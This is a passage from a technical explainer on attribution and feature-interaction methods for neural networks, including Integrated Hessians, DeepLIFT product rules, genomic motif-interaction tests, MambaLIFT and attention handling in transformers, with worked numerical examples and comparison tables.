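The second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is the rate at which the slope for one input changes as the other input moves. The table of these second derivatives is called the Hessian, hence the method's name, Integrated Hessians. The order of the inputs doesn't matter, so Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ. Each input also has a self term, Γᵢᵢ, which is what remains of φᵢ after subtracting its cross terms with the other inputs. All the terms add up to f(x) − f(x′).

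Integrating along the path matters because second derivatives, like ordinary gradients, can be zero where the output has levelled off. Janizek and colleagues trained a network to be on if exactly one of two inputs is on. Its output is about zero both when the inputs are off and when they are both on, and integrated gradients gives the same scores in the two cases. The second derivatives are zero at all four combinations of inputs. Integrated Hessians samples the steeper region between these combinations and finds the negative interaction that cancels the inputs' separate effects.

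The simplest function with an interaction is f = x₁x₂, with a reference of zeros. Either input alone gives an output of 0, so the four-run difference assigns the whole product to the pair. Integrated gradients gives each input half of the product, φ₁ = φ₂ = x₁x₂/2. Applying it again to φ₁ splits that half equally between Γ₁₁ and Γ₁₂, so each gets a quarter of the product. Applying it to φ₂ gives the same split between Γ₂₁ and Γ₂₂.

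| Method | Share of x₁x₂ for the pair | Share for x₁ by itself | Share for x₂ by itself | Cost for all pairs of n inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-run difference | 1 | 0 | 0 | about n²/2 runs |
| DFIM's procedure, using integrated gradients | ½ in each direction | 0 | 0 | n + 1 attributions |
| Integrated Hessians | ¼ in each cross term | ¼ | ¼ | about n backward passes per sampled point |

Janizek and colleagues interpret the self term as an input's main effect, with its interactions removed. This is misleading for x₁x₂, because neither input has any effect without the other, yet the two self terms together contain half of the interaction.

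For other functions, Integrated Hessians can miss the interaction completely. One example is f = 4x₁³x₂ − 3x₁x₂ at (1, 1). The output is 1, and it falls to 0 if either input is removed, so the four-run difference is 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ three quarters of the first term and x₂ one quarter, so each cross term gets ¾ × ¼ = 3/16 of it. Each cross term also gets a quarter of the second term, so its total is 4 × 3/16 − 3 × 1/4 = 0. The shares of the two terms cancel, as they can in integrated gradients, so Integrated Hessians gives an interaction of zero even though the inputs' entire effect is joint.

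### Why ReLU needs a smooth substitute

A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero within each piece. The slopes change only at the kinks between pieces, where a ReLU switches on or off and the second derivative doesn't exist. A program that samples points along the path almost never lands on a kink, so it would report zero for every cross term, even if the output depends on both inputs together.

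Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz)), without retraining. (Their printed formula has a minus sign in the exponent, which would flip the curve left to right.) Softplus turns each kink into a smooth bend about 1/β wide, where the second derivative is nonzero. A larger β keeps the network closer to the original but makes the bends narrower, so finding them takes more sampled points. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of points that grows with the number of inputs and with the square of β.

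In this example, the reference is (0, 0) and both inputs are 1. For the network that needs both inputs, max(0, i₁ + i₂ − 1), each cross term approaches (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, as softplus approaches ReLU. For the network where either input is enough, each cross term approaches about −0.17. Integrated Hessians therefore distinguishes the two networks, although its values are much smaller than the four-run differences of 1 and −1.

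It does worse on the minimum of 3 and 1. The kink lies where i₁ = i₂, and the straight path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) touches it only at the start. As softplus approaches ReLU, the cross terms shrink towards zero, although the interaction is 1. In practice, Janizek and colleagues average over several references from the training data, which helps because some of the paths from those references cross the kink.

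Researchers tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with ten inputs and 20 planted interactions between pairs. They removed the highest-ranked interactions and retrained to see how fast the error rose. The paper's main text reports that Integrated Hessians did better than all four alternatives on every kind of interaction tested, but the caption to the results makes an exception for a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index. That version is much slower, and would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours with 500 inputs and 1,000 examples. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives when there were few inputs, but its running time grew more slowly as inputs were added, because graphics processors can calculate second derivatives in parallel.

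Integrated Hessians can also help explain why one model is better than another. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, classified the sentence "this movie was not bad" as positive, while a simpler convolutional network classified it as negative. Integrated Hessians showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

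### Planting an interaction in DNA

A four-run difference describes the network correctly, since it only compares the network's own outputs, but the data may not contain the same interaction. Researchers usually don't know which motifs interact in real DNA, so they test their methods on simulated sequences where they chose the interacting motifs in advance.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran one such test in a 2017 simulation, using a network with one output for the GATA1 motif, one for TAL1, and one for both together. For each test sequence, they found the five places that best matched a motif and added up the scores of the letters in each place. For the output that requires both motifs, a TAL1 match should score higher if the sequence also contains GATA1. The test resembles DFIM's procedure, but it compares different sequences instead of changing one.

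| Method | Scores for TAL1 |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation × input | No strong match missed, but the same scores with and without GATA1, and false credit for the GATA1 output |
| Gradient×input | Some strong matches missed, and a sudden jump in score at a moderately good match |
| Integrated gradients | Some strong matches missed |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | Some strong matches missed |
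| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel everywhere | No strong match missed, but noisy scores |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel after them | No strong match missed, and less noise |

A match counts as missed here if its total score is zero or less for the output that requires both motifs. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, found the motif every time but did not detect the cooperation between the two motifs. The jump in the gradient×input scores is the same fault as in the ReLU with a bias of −10, and it could give a weak, accidental match too high a score.

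The mixed version avoids the noise from pattern detectors that stay off. It also suits this network's design, which averages each detector's activations over the whole sequence and passes the averages to the fully connected layer. Because the motifs were placed at random, that layer is the natural place for the network to combine them, and RevealCancel is useful where inputs combine.

Greenside and colleagues tested DFIM on a similar task. They generated 60,000 sequences and labelled a sequence positive only if it contained both the ELF1 and SIX5 motifs. They also randomly inserted two other motifs, AP1 and TAL1, into positive and negative sequences. The network classified every validation sequence correctly, and only pairs of ELF1 and SIX5 had high interaction scores.

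They then applied DFIM to a network trained on real binding data from blood cells. GATA1 and TAL1 interacted most strongly when their motifs were within 20 letters of each other, though some pairs interacted when about 70 letters apart. A separate study of genetic variants found that mutations in GATA1 motifs affect TAL1 binding up to 75 letters away, which makes the longer-range interactions more plausible.

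### False interactions between independent motifs

*Look at the Loss* (Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) points out a gap in the ELF1 and SIX5 test. AP1 and TAL1 were unrelated to the label, so the network could predict it without responding to them. A harder test uses two motifs that both affect the label but act independently.

Finkelstein and colleagues built two datasets of 100-letter sequences with GATA1 and TAL1 motifs. The network had to predict how strongly proteins bind to each sequence, measured as a count. In the control data, the expected count was 100q, where q is the sum of the binding probabilities for both motifs across the sequence, so the motifs' effects were additive. In the second dataset, the expected count was 60q^1.5, so two motifs together raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. For each dataset, they trained 45 networks, using three architectures,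 three strengths of regularisation and five random starts. They measured the interaction with the four-run difference, replacing motifs with random letters that matched neither motif.

All 45 networks trained on the control data had large interactions between the motifs, even though the data contained none. These interactions were significantly larger than those at the same positions in shuffled sequences. Earlier studies, including the one on DFIM, had used this comparison to decide which interactions to trust. But shuffling destroys the motifs, so the shuffled sequences have only small effects to combine. The comparison therefore mostly shows that the motifs affect the output, and is weak evidence that they interact.

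One cause was that the networks learned to predict 2√(count + 3/8), a common transformation that evens out the noise in counts, instead of the count itself. Suppose the counts are 0 with neither motif, 100 with either one and 200 with both. The interaction is zero in counts but about −10.5 after the transformation, so the network must learn a negative interaction to predict correctly. If its transformed prediction for both motifs is too low by 1, the predicted count falls from 200 to about 186, creating a false interaction of about −14.

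Finkelstein and colleagues found several other causes:

- Some networks had trouble detecting motifs near the ends of a sequence and seem to have learned interactions to compensate. Padding the ends with zeros removed this pattern, but large false interactions remained.
- Networks with larger errors on test data tended to have larger false interactions, which suggests that training had stopped at a poor solution.
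- Removing the interactions hurt predictions more on the training data than on new data, a sign of overfitting.
- In some networks, the interaction corrected an error in the motifs' separate effects.

The proposed test subtracts the interaction from each prediction and checks whether the error on new data gets worse, as it should if the interaction is real. With errors compared sequence by sequence, the test confirmed the interaction in all 45 networks trained on the data with a real one. It correctly rejected the false interaction in 44 of the 45 control networks without padding, but in only 26 of 45 with padding. Comparing the two overall distributions of errors instead classified every network correctly.

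The second comparison probably succeeds because it ignores small improvements, so it could also miss a weak but real interaction. Finkelstein and colleagues warn that its perfect result may not hold in other settings, and they recommend checking whether the interaction improves predictions in several architectures. Their test is for people who want to learn about biology from a model. Someone who wants to know what the model does should keep the false interactions in the explanation, because they affect its predictions.

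### Surrogate models and large-scale perturbation

The methods so far measure interactions at one input. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) introduced SQUID, which measures them over a neighbourhood of similar inputs. SQUID makes 100,000 copies of a DNA sequence, mutating each letter with a probability of 10%, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a surrogate model, a simpler formula that approximates the network's predictions. This formula can sum a term for each letter at each position and a term for each pair, which measures the pair's interaction, and then pass the total through a curve that can level off.

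Seitz and colleagues fitted such models to 50 sequences that each had two binding sites for the protein AP-1. Mutations within the same site had positive interactions, because one mutation can destroy the site and a second then does no further harm. The interactions were negative when the mutations were in different sites, because each site can partly compensate for the loss of the other, so losing both does more harm than the sum of losing each alone.

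Including the shared curve changed the interactions measured in one sequence with three AP-1 sites. With the curve, some pairs of sites had positive interactions and others had negative ones. Without it, every pair had a positive interaction of similar size, because the pair terms had to account for the output levelling off as sites were lost. The four-run difference has the same problem of scale, since it counts levelling off as an interaction between the inputs, whereas SQUID attributes it to the shared curve.

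SQUID's pair terms became difficult to fit for sequences longer than about 100 letters. A 100-letter sequence already has 4,950 pairs of positions. Surrogate models are still used for smaller questions. In 2026, *PoolParty*, which presents software for designing sets of DNA sequences, used a surrogate model to study how an extra cutting site near an existing one affects the output of SpliceAI, a network that predicts where cells cut and join RNA.

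Toneyan and Koo (2023) measure interactions in longer sequences with CREME, a toolkit described in *Interpreting Cis-Regulatory Interactions from Large-Scale Deep Neural Networks for Genomics*. CREME divides Enformer's input of about 400,000 letters into tiles of 5,000 letters and shuffles the letters within a tile to remove its effect. To find groups of enhancers, it finds the tile whose shuffling lowers a gene's predicted activity the most, keeps that tile shuffled, and searches for the next one. It then compares the combined drop with the sum of the drops from shuffling each tile separately.

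Toneyan and Koo examined 152 sequences where the DNA around a gene's starting point raised its activity. In 65 of them, the enhancers' effects were roughly additive. In 59, the enhancers were redundant, so shuffling one tile at a time made each look unimportant. In the other 28, the enhancers depended on each other, so the drops in activity from shuffling each tile separately added up to more than the activity that could be lost. Averaged over all 152 sequences, the effects looked largely additive because redundancy and dependence shifted the average in opposite directions.

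CREME measures how the network responds to losing large regions, without scoring individual letters. The search doesn't try every combination of tiles, so it can miss a group that matters only as a whole. Shuffled DNA can also differ from anything in the training data, which makes the predictions less reliable. The 2024 version, *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks*, also searches for the smaller elements within a region that produce its effect.

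### Reading interactions from attention

Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, search for interactions using a self-attention layer built into the network. This layer calculates a weight for how much each position in a sequence draws on every other position. Their method, SATORI 2.0, looks for pairs of pattern detectors with unusually high weights between them and matches the detectors to known motifs. During training, a penalty on spread-out attention pushes the network to concentrate its weights on a few positions.

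Jabeen and Ben-Hur planted 40, 60 or 80 interacting pairs of motifs in simulated sequences of 300 letters. With the penalty, SATORI identified the pairs more accurately than DFIM in all three datasets. On the deeper of two architectures, it also ran more than 100 times faster, because it reads the weights directly and doesn't need a backward pass.

Finding the right pairs is still difficult. In one comparison on the dataset with 60 pairs, the basic SATORI network had an F1 score of 0.33, and adding a recurrent layer raised it to 0.36. F1 combines the share of reported pairs that are real with the share of real pairs that the method reports, and a perfect score is 1. The deeper architecture classified sequences better but was slightly worse at revealing the planted pairs, so a more accurate network isn't necessarily easier to interpret.

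SATORI also needs a network with a suitable attention layer near its input, whereas DFIM works on networks without one. Attention weights aren't measured in units of output. They can help identify which two motifs to examine, but the four runs are still needed to find out whether those motifs reinforce each other, replace each other or have no joint effect.

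## How is the method applied to attention, normalisation and recurrent memory?

DeepLIFT's Linear rule needs weights that are the same for the reference and the actual input, and its Rescale rule needs a nonlinearity with only one input. Many current networks contain operations that meet neither condition. Attention layers multiply activations by weights that they compute from the input. Normalisation layers divide each unit by a scale that depends on all the units in the layer. In newer recurrent networks, the input determines how much of the state carries over from one step of a sequence to the next. Adding a rule for products to the two original rules is enough to handle all of these operations.

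### Products of two activations

Suppose y = ab, and let a⁰ and b⁰ be the values on the reference. Replacing a with a⁰ + Δa and b with b⁰ + Δb, then subtracting a⁰b⁰, gives

Δy = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb

The term b⁰Δa comes from the change in a alone, and a⁰Δb from the change in b alone. ΔaΔb is their interaction, and the symmetric rule gives half of it to each factor:

share of a = b⁰Δa + ½ΔaΔb

share of b = a⁰Δb + ½ΔaΔb

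Say a rises from 2 to 5 and b from 1 to 3, so that their product y rises from 2 to 15. Then a gets 1·3 + ½·6 = 6 and b gets 2·2 + ½·6 = 7, which add up to the change of 13. The multiplier for a is b⁰ + ½Δb = 2, the average of b's values in the two runs. Multiplying each factor's change by the derivative at the new values would give 9 and 10, for a total of 19, because that counts the interaction of 6 twice.

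Shrikumar and colleagues derived this rule in 2016 and called its multipliers "viable choices", because other splits also add up to Δy. Splitting the interaction term equally between two multiplied factors gives their Shapley values. The rule never divides by a Δ, so it stays stable when a change is tiny.

DeepLIFT was motivated partly by gates, which many recurrent networks use to multiply a signal by an activation between 0 and 1. A sigmoid usually computes this activation, and its slope is close to zero when the gate is fully open, so a gradient gives almost no credit to the inputs that opened the gate. Suppose the gate is about 0 on the reference input and about 1 on the actual input, while the signal is 5 on both. The product rule then credits the gate with about 5, and the Rescale rule passes that credit back through the sigmoid.

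In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to Mamba, a family of recurrent models. Gradient×input counted the credit twice at every gate, so they halved the gradient there. This is the symmetric rule with a reference of zero for both factors, and they found that it worked better than giving all the credit to one factor.

### Products of three activations

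For a product of three factors, applying the two-factor rule twice gives contributions that depend on how the factors are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, with each product split equally. Computing (2 × 3) × 4 assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the factors, while computing 2 × (3 × 4) assigns 12, 6 and 6. Both calculations compute the same function, so this is another failure of implementation invariance.

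Kakati and Puhan avoid the choice by expanding the whole product at once. For y = abc, each factor gets all of the term for its own change, half of each term it shares with one other factor, and a third of the term that all three share:

share of a = b⁰c⁰Δa + ½c⁰ΔaΔb + ½b⁰ΔaΔc + ⅓ΔaΔbΔc

They prove that this equals both the average over the three possible groupings and the Shapley value of the product. For 2 × 3 × 4 with all references set to zero, each factor gets 8.

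Suppose the three factors have nonzero references, all equal to 1. If a rises to 2, b to 3 and c to 4, the product rises by 23, from 1 to 24.

| Rule | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-factor rule | 5.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Grouped as (ab)c | 5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Grouped as a(bc) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Grouped as (ac)b | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Change a, then b, then c | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| Change c, then b, then a | 12 | 8 | 3 |

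Every row sums to 23. The groupings are fairly close to the three-factor rule, whereas changing the factors one after another assigns the interactions to whichever factor changes last.

### Division by a shared scale

LayerNorm subtracts the layer's mean from each unit, divides by the layer's standard deviation, then applies a learned weight and shift to each unit. Gradient×input loses almost all the credit at this step. Doubling every centred input leaves the output nearly unchanged, so the inputs' credits sum to nearly zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that the total credit shrinks to a fraction ε/(ε + variance), where ε is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They call this "relevance collapse".

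Their remedy is to treat the scale as a constant, which turns LayerNorm into a weighted sum. Kakati and Puhan instead let credit pass through the scale, one operation at a time:

1. The Linear rule handles the learned weight, and the shift cancels because it is the same in both runs.
2. Each output is a centred input ξᵢ times r, the reciprocal of the standard deviation, so the product rule divides its credit between ξᵢ and r. Every unit in the layer uses r, so r collects credit from all of them.
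3. The variance v determines r by itself, so the Rescale rule passes r's credit to v.
4. The variance is the average of the squares of d centred inputs. A square changes by exactly (ξᵢ⁰ + ξᵢ)Δξᵢ, so the multiplier from v to ξᵢ is (ξᵢ⁰ + ξᵢ)/d.
5. Subtracting the mean is a weighted sum, which the Linear rule covers.

In a smaller example without the centring step, two units, x₁ and x₂, share the scale s = √((x₁² + x₂²)/2), and the output of interest is y = x₁/s. On the reference input, both units are 1, so s = 1 and y = 1. On the actual input, x₁ is still 1 but x₂ is 7, so s = 5 and y = 0.2.

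| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total | Quantity to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.196 | −0.196 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Scale held fixed | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Credit through the scale, with the reference | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Holding the scale fixed correctly identifies x₁ as the source of the remaining 0.2, but it can't show that x₂ suppressed the output by enlarging the scale. Passing credit through the scale assigns the whole 0.8 drop to x₂, the only input that changed.

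### Carrying a state forward

Kakati and Puhan built their method, MambaLIFT, for VMamba, an image classifier from the Mamba family. VMamba turns its grid of image features into four sequences by reading the grid along rows and columns in both directions. For each sequence it updates a state h at every step t:

hₜ = āₜhₜ₋₁ + τₜBₜuₜ, with āₜ = exp(τₜA)

yₜ = Cₜhₜ + Duₜ

Here uₜ is the current feature and yₜ the output. A and D are fixed after training, but the network computes τₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the input. These three control how quickly the state fades, what enters it and what the network reads from it, a process known as selection.

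The two-factor rule covers āₜhₜ₋₁ and Cₜhₜ, the three-factor rule covers τₜBₜuₜ, and the Rescale rule covers the exponential. Each state has two uses, since it contributes to the current output and to the next state. Writing m(·) for the multiplier to the class score, the backward pass therefore computes

m(hₜ) = (average of Cₜ) · m(yₜ) + (average of āₜ₊₁) · m(hₜ₊₁)

Each average is over the reference and actual runs. The calculation starts at the last step and moves back through the sequence.

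Small choices in this rule compound over many steps. Suppose ā is 0.5 on the reference and 0.9 on the actual input at every step. The symmetric rule multiplies credit by 0.7 at each step, which leaves about 3% after ten steps. Using the actual value leaves 35%, and using the reference value leaves 0.1%. All three conserve the total if the rest goes to ā, but they divide the credit differently between the early part of the sequence and the ā values that preserved the state.

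MambaLRP avoids this by treating τₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ as constants, which makes the state a weighted sum of past inputs. The resulting attributions show which content reached the output, but they don't credit the inputs for helping to select that content.

### Several uses of one variable

Modern networks also often use the same value in several places. In VMamba, uₜ both enters the state and bypasses it through the term Duₜ, and it also helps compute τₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ. Most blocks also have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output.

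In the one-variable example y = x + max(0, x − 1), suppose x rises from a reference of 0 to 3. The direct path contributes 3 to the change in y and the ReLU path contributes 2, so their multipliers are 1 and 2/3. Together they give x a multiplier of 5/3, which accounts for the full change of 5. If the backward pass continued after adding only one of these multipliers, the earlier layers would receive credit for only 3 or 2.

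Adding the multipliers where routes meet includes every route in one pass. Following each route separately to the input and adding the results there would give the same scores, because the remaining steps only multiply and add, but the number of routes doubles at every branch. The smaller VMamba has 14 blocks with two residual connections each, and these connections alone create 2²⁸, or about 268 million, routes.

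Kakati and Puhan tested what happens when the calculation keeps only some of the routes at a shared variable. The scores added up to between 0.03 and 2.44 times the correct total, depending on which routes they kept. The rank correlation with the complete map ranged from 0.44 to 0.94, where 1 means the pixels rank in the same order in both maps.

### MambaLIFT's design and audit

Besides a score for each pixel, MambaLIFT reports contributions by block, reading direction and mechanism, separating the content that enters the state from selection and from the direct skip. In the smaller model, content contributed positively in all 14 blocks, while selection contributed negatively in nine. State memory, the part that influences the output at least one step after it enters the state, supplied 21% of the credit in the recurrent part of the first block and roughly 60% or more in many later ones.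 In Kakati and Puhan's own interventions, these credit figures poorly predicted the effect of changing a mechanism.

For convolutions, MambaLIFT departs from DeepLIFT and uses a rule from layer-wise relevance propagation that strengthens contributions with the same sign as the unit's overall change, relative to opposing ones. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a change of 2, the Linear rule keeps those values. MambaLIFT multiplies the 3 by 1.15, then rescales both numbers so that they again add up to 2, which gives about 2.82 and −0.82. Kakati and Puhan chose the strength of this adjustment using pixel tests on a separate set of images.

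The audit of MambaLIFT's sums used a double-precision copy of each network that stored every state, and found only rounding error at its 138 and 194 points. The copy's change in class score differed from the original's by a median of less than two parts in ten million, so the audit covered practically the same computation.

MambaLRP's attribution sums differed from the class score by a median of 31% on the smaller model and 19% on the larger one. These gaps don't measure the error in its maps, because MambaLRP explains the score itself, and some of the credit goes to biases and LayerNorm shifts instead of the inputs. Those terms cancel when a method explains a difference from a reference.

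Kakati and Puhan planted four faults to see whether their checks would notice:

- swapped reading directions
- missing routes for uₜ
- a single-precision backward pass through the recurrence
- a wrong derivative for the SiLU nonlinearity where its input hadn't changed

The wrong derivative was the only error that the conservation check couldn't catch, because it affects only inputs with a Δ of zero, which contribute zero whatever the multiplier. It was found by comparing the multipliers with the gradient for a reference very close to the input. This comparison works only with the ordinary Linear rule for convolutions, so it can't be used to check the adjusted version that produces the final maps.

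### The same total, different maps

Even a correct implementation requires a choice of rule. Kakati and Puhan replaced the three-factor rule for τₜBₜuₜ with alternatives and compared the resulting maps on 1,000 images. They did the same for the rule that carries the state from one step to the next.

| Change to the rules | Total, as a share of the correct one | Rank correlation with the original map |
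|---|---|---|
| Two-factor rule applied twice, three groupings | 1 | 0.995 to 0.997 |
| Factors changed in the order τ, B, u | 1 | 0.83 |
| Factors changed in the order u, B, τ | 1 | 0.85 |
| Interactions left out | −0.007 | 0.15 |
| State carried with the actual ā | 1 | 0.94 |
| State carried with the reference ā | 1 | 0.54 |

The grouping problem that You and colleagues identified is real but has little effect here. How the rule shares an interaction matters much more, and leaving the interactions out reduces the total from 1 to about zero. The rules that keep the total at 1 all satisfy conservation, so conservation can't be used to choose among them. The symmetric versions are preferable in that they don't depend on an arbitrary order, but a correlation with MambaLIFT's own map doesn't show which map is most faithful to the network.

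Memory also carries an input's influence across many steps. When Kakati and Puhan gave each input credit only for outputs at the same step, the correlation with the full map was 0.78. Including outputs within 64 steps raised it to 0.98, and 256 steps raised it to nearly 1.

All this makes MambaLIFT slow. One explanation of the smaller model took 2.17 seconds, compared with 0.056 seconds for MambaLRP and 0.19 seconds for integrated gradients with 30 sampled points. On the larger model, MambaLIFT took 3.23 seconds. DeepLIFT originally appealed to people partly because it was faster than integrated gradients, but this double-precision implementation took about eleven times as long on the smaller model.

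### Attention in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to move information between tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares one token's query with every token's key, uses a softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A token can therefore affect the output by supplying a value or by changing the weights.

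Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) made an early attempt to apply DeepLIFT to a model with attention in *Whatcha lookin' at?*. They used BERT, a language model, which had been trained to find answers in a paragraph. They had to rewrite the backward pass because PyTorch's tools didn't support such complex modules. They don't state their rules for the products or the softmax in attention, and their results are coloured maps of a few examples. In one, the scores at the output were concentrated on "late 1990s", the correct answer to a question about when Beyoncé became popular. This is weak evidence that the method traced the model's reasoning, because the outputs they explained were the start and end words of the answer.

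In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed holding the attention weights and the normalisation scale fixed, so that attention becomes an ordinary weighted sum of values. In code, this means marking the weights and scales as constants and computing gradient×input. This conserves the credit but assigns none to the queries.

AttnLRP, a 2024 variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, keeps the normalisation scale fixed but passes credit through the attention weights. It splits the credit for each product equally between its two factors and uses gradient×input for the softmax (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*). The softmax step doesn't conserve the total credit.

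Suppose a token attends to two words with values of 10 and 0. On a neutral reference, each word has a weight of 0.5, so the output is 5. On the actual input, a question word changes the query and raises the first word's weight to 0.9, so the output becomes 9.

- With the weights held fixed, the first word gets all 9 and the question word gets nothing.
- AttnLRP gives 4.5 to the first word's value and 4.5 to its weight. Only about 1 of the latter gets back through the softmax, and the rest disappears.
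- With the reference and the product rule, the values get nothing because they didn't change, and the attention weights get the whole increase of 4.

So holding the attention weights fixed leaves out why the model attended to a word. AttnLRP includes that step but can lose most of its credit when one attention weight is near 1, because the softmax has then levelled off and its slope is nearly zero. DeepLIFT was meant to solve this same problem. The reference-based calculation keeps the credit, but it doesn't show that the model copied its answer from the first word, because that word has the same value on the reference.

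A full DeepLIFT treatment would also need a rule for the softmax, which has several inputs. It could be broken into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and products, much as Kakati and Puhan break LayerNorm into simpler operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues for this approach in layer-wise relevance propagation, because a few rules for basic operations can cover any number of new layer types. MambaLIFT doesn't test the approach on attention, because VMamba uses a recurrent scan instead.

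### Which choice works better?

No single choice worked best for every model in the experiments. Arras and colleagues asked language models to choose between singular and plural verbs, then checked how highly each method ranked the verb's subject. A study by You and colleagues compared token scores for BERT with the effect of removing each token. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the scores separated inputs that matter from inputs that don't, in models that identify cell types from gene activity. Higher numbers in the table are better, but numbers from different tests aren't comparable.

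| Test | Attention weights held fixed | Credit passes through the weights (AttnLRP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the subject, BERT-base | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Ranking the subject, GPT-2 small | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Ranking the subject, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Match with token removal, short film reviews | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Match with token removal, long film reviews | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Cell types, Gemma2-2B | 1.09 | 0.95 |
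| Cell types, Pythia-410M | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| Cell types, scGPT | 4.95 | 5.14 |

Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the model families differ, given how similar their components are. Their test also assumes that a model which picks the right verb relied on the subject, which is plausible but not guaranteed. The advantage of fixed weights on short reviews depends on the measure. When You and colleagues removed tokens cumulatively in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on these reviews, at 0.83 against 0.79. Removing one token at a time misses redundant tokens, so agreement with its results isn't a complete standard for judging explanations.

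You et al. found that holding the attention weights fixed helped most in the middle and later layers. They suspect the softmax rule is responsible, partly because a softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. AttnLRP can credit inputs for these default weights. A reference that also produces equal weights would remove the problem, because their Δ would then be zero.

*Playing the Network Backward* reports that holding attention weights fixed in image transformers localises objects better than taking an ordinary gradient through the whole attention block (0.711 compared with 0.624). It describes the result as an explanation of the network given the attention pattern that actually occurred, which is an accurate description of any scores from this approach.

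Current practice therefore varies. For the cell-type models, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues always held the normalisation scale fixed, but they tested both attention rules on each model and chose between them. The choice of attention rule may sometimes matter little. In another of their models, which predicts how cells respond to changes in their genes, switching the rule in one component barely changed the ranking of inputs, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946.

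Researchers who score hidden units in language models often hold both fixed. *RelP* (2025) does so to estimate what would happen if a component took its activation from another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same approach and halves the gradient at gated products. It scores a component by multiplying the difference between the component's activations on two inputs by a modified derivative. This resembles a DeepLIFT contribution, but the derivative comes from one of the two runs instead of an average over both. If a rises from 2 to 5 and b from 1 to 3, their product rises by 13, but holding b at its reference value credits a with only 3 and b with nothing.

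*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several of these options, including one that again passes credit through the queries and keys but no longer conserves it, and another with a softmax rule that does conserve it. "Relevance" scores reported in two papers for the same language model may therefore measure different things, so a reader needs to know which parts were held fixed in each before comparing them.

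## How much does the choice of reference change the explanation?

DeepLIFT's scores add up to f(input) − f(reference), so choosing a reference means choosing which difference to explain. An input that equals its reference value always gets a score of zero, however much the network relies on it. A network with two pixels shows how much this can matter:

y = max(0, p₁ − p₂)

Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and y measures how much brighter the left pixel is than the right one. Suppose the left pixel is white and the right one is black, so y is 1.

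| Reference | Output on the reference | Credit to the white pixel | Credit to the black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both white | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the white pixel differs from a black reference, so it gets all the credit, which moves to the black pixel when the reference is white. The output rises from 0 to 1 in every row, so neither the output nor summation-to-delta gives a reason to prefer one row over the others. Each row correctly explains the rise from its own reference.

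### Common references

For images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a reference of all zeros, the value of the black background. This works for the strokes, but the empty centre of a 0 matches the reference and so gets no credit, even if the network uses it to tell a 0 from an 8.

An all-zeros reference also means different things in different models. In Kakati and Puhan's experiments, zero stands for the mean colour because preprocessing shifts the pixel values. In a model whose features all run from 0 to 1, it can mean that every measurement is at its minimum.

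| Reference | Reason to use it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Often the background, or the absence of a feature | Features that really are zero get no credit, and an all-zero input may be impossible |
| Average values | A typical level for every feature | The combination may not resemble any real example |
| Blurred copy | Removes detail but keeps the rough layout | Whatever survives the blur gets little credit |
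| Random noise | Doesn't favour a particular colour | The scores depend on the draw, and noise looks nothing like the training data |
| Real example | Realistic values | The example's peculiarities affect the scores |
| Many references | Evens out the peculiarities of each one | More computation, and the scores describe a difference from a whole group |

### Averaging scores or averaging inputs

As with DeepSHAP, averaging the scores from several references can give a different result from scoring once against the averaged reference. In the two-pixel network, suppose one reference is the actual image and the other is its mirror image, with black on the left and white on the right. Their average is a uniform grey, for which the network outputs 0.

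| Procedure | White pixel | Black pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the references, then score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score against each reference, then average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The network's outputs on the two references average 0.5, so only the second total matches the difference being explained. Kakati and Puhan also average the scores rather than the references.

### References for DNA

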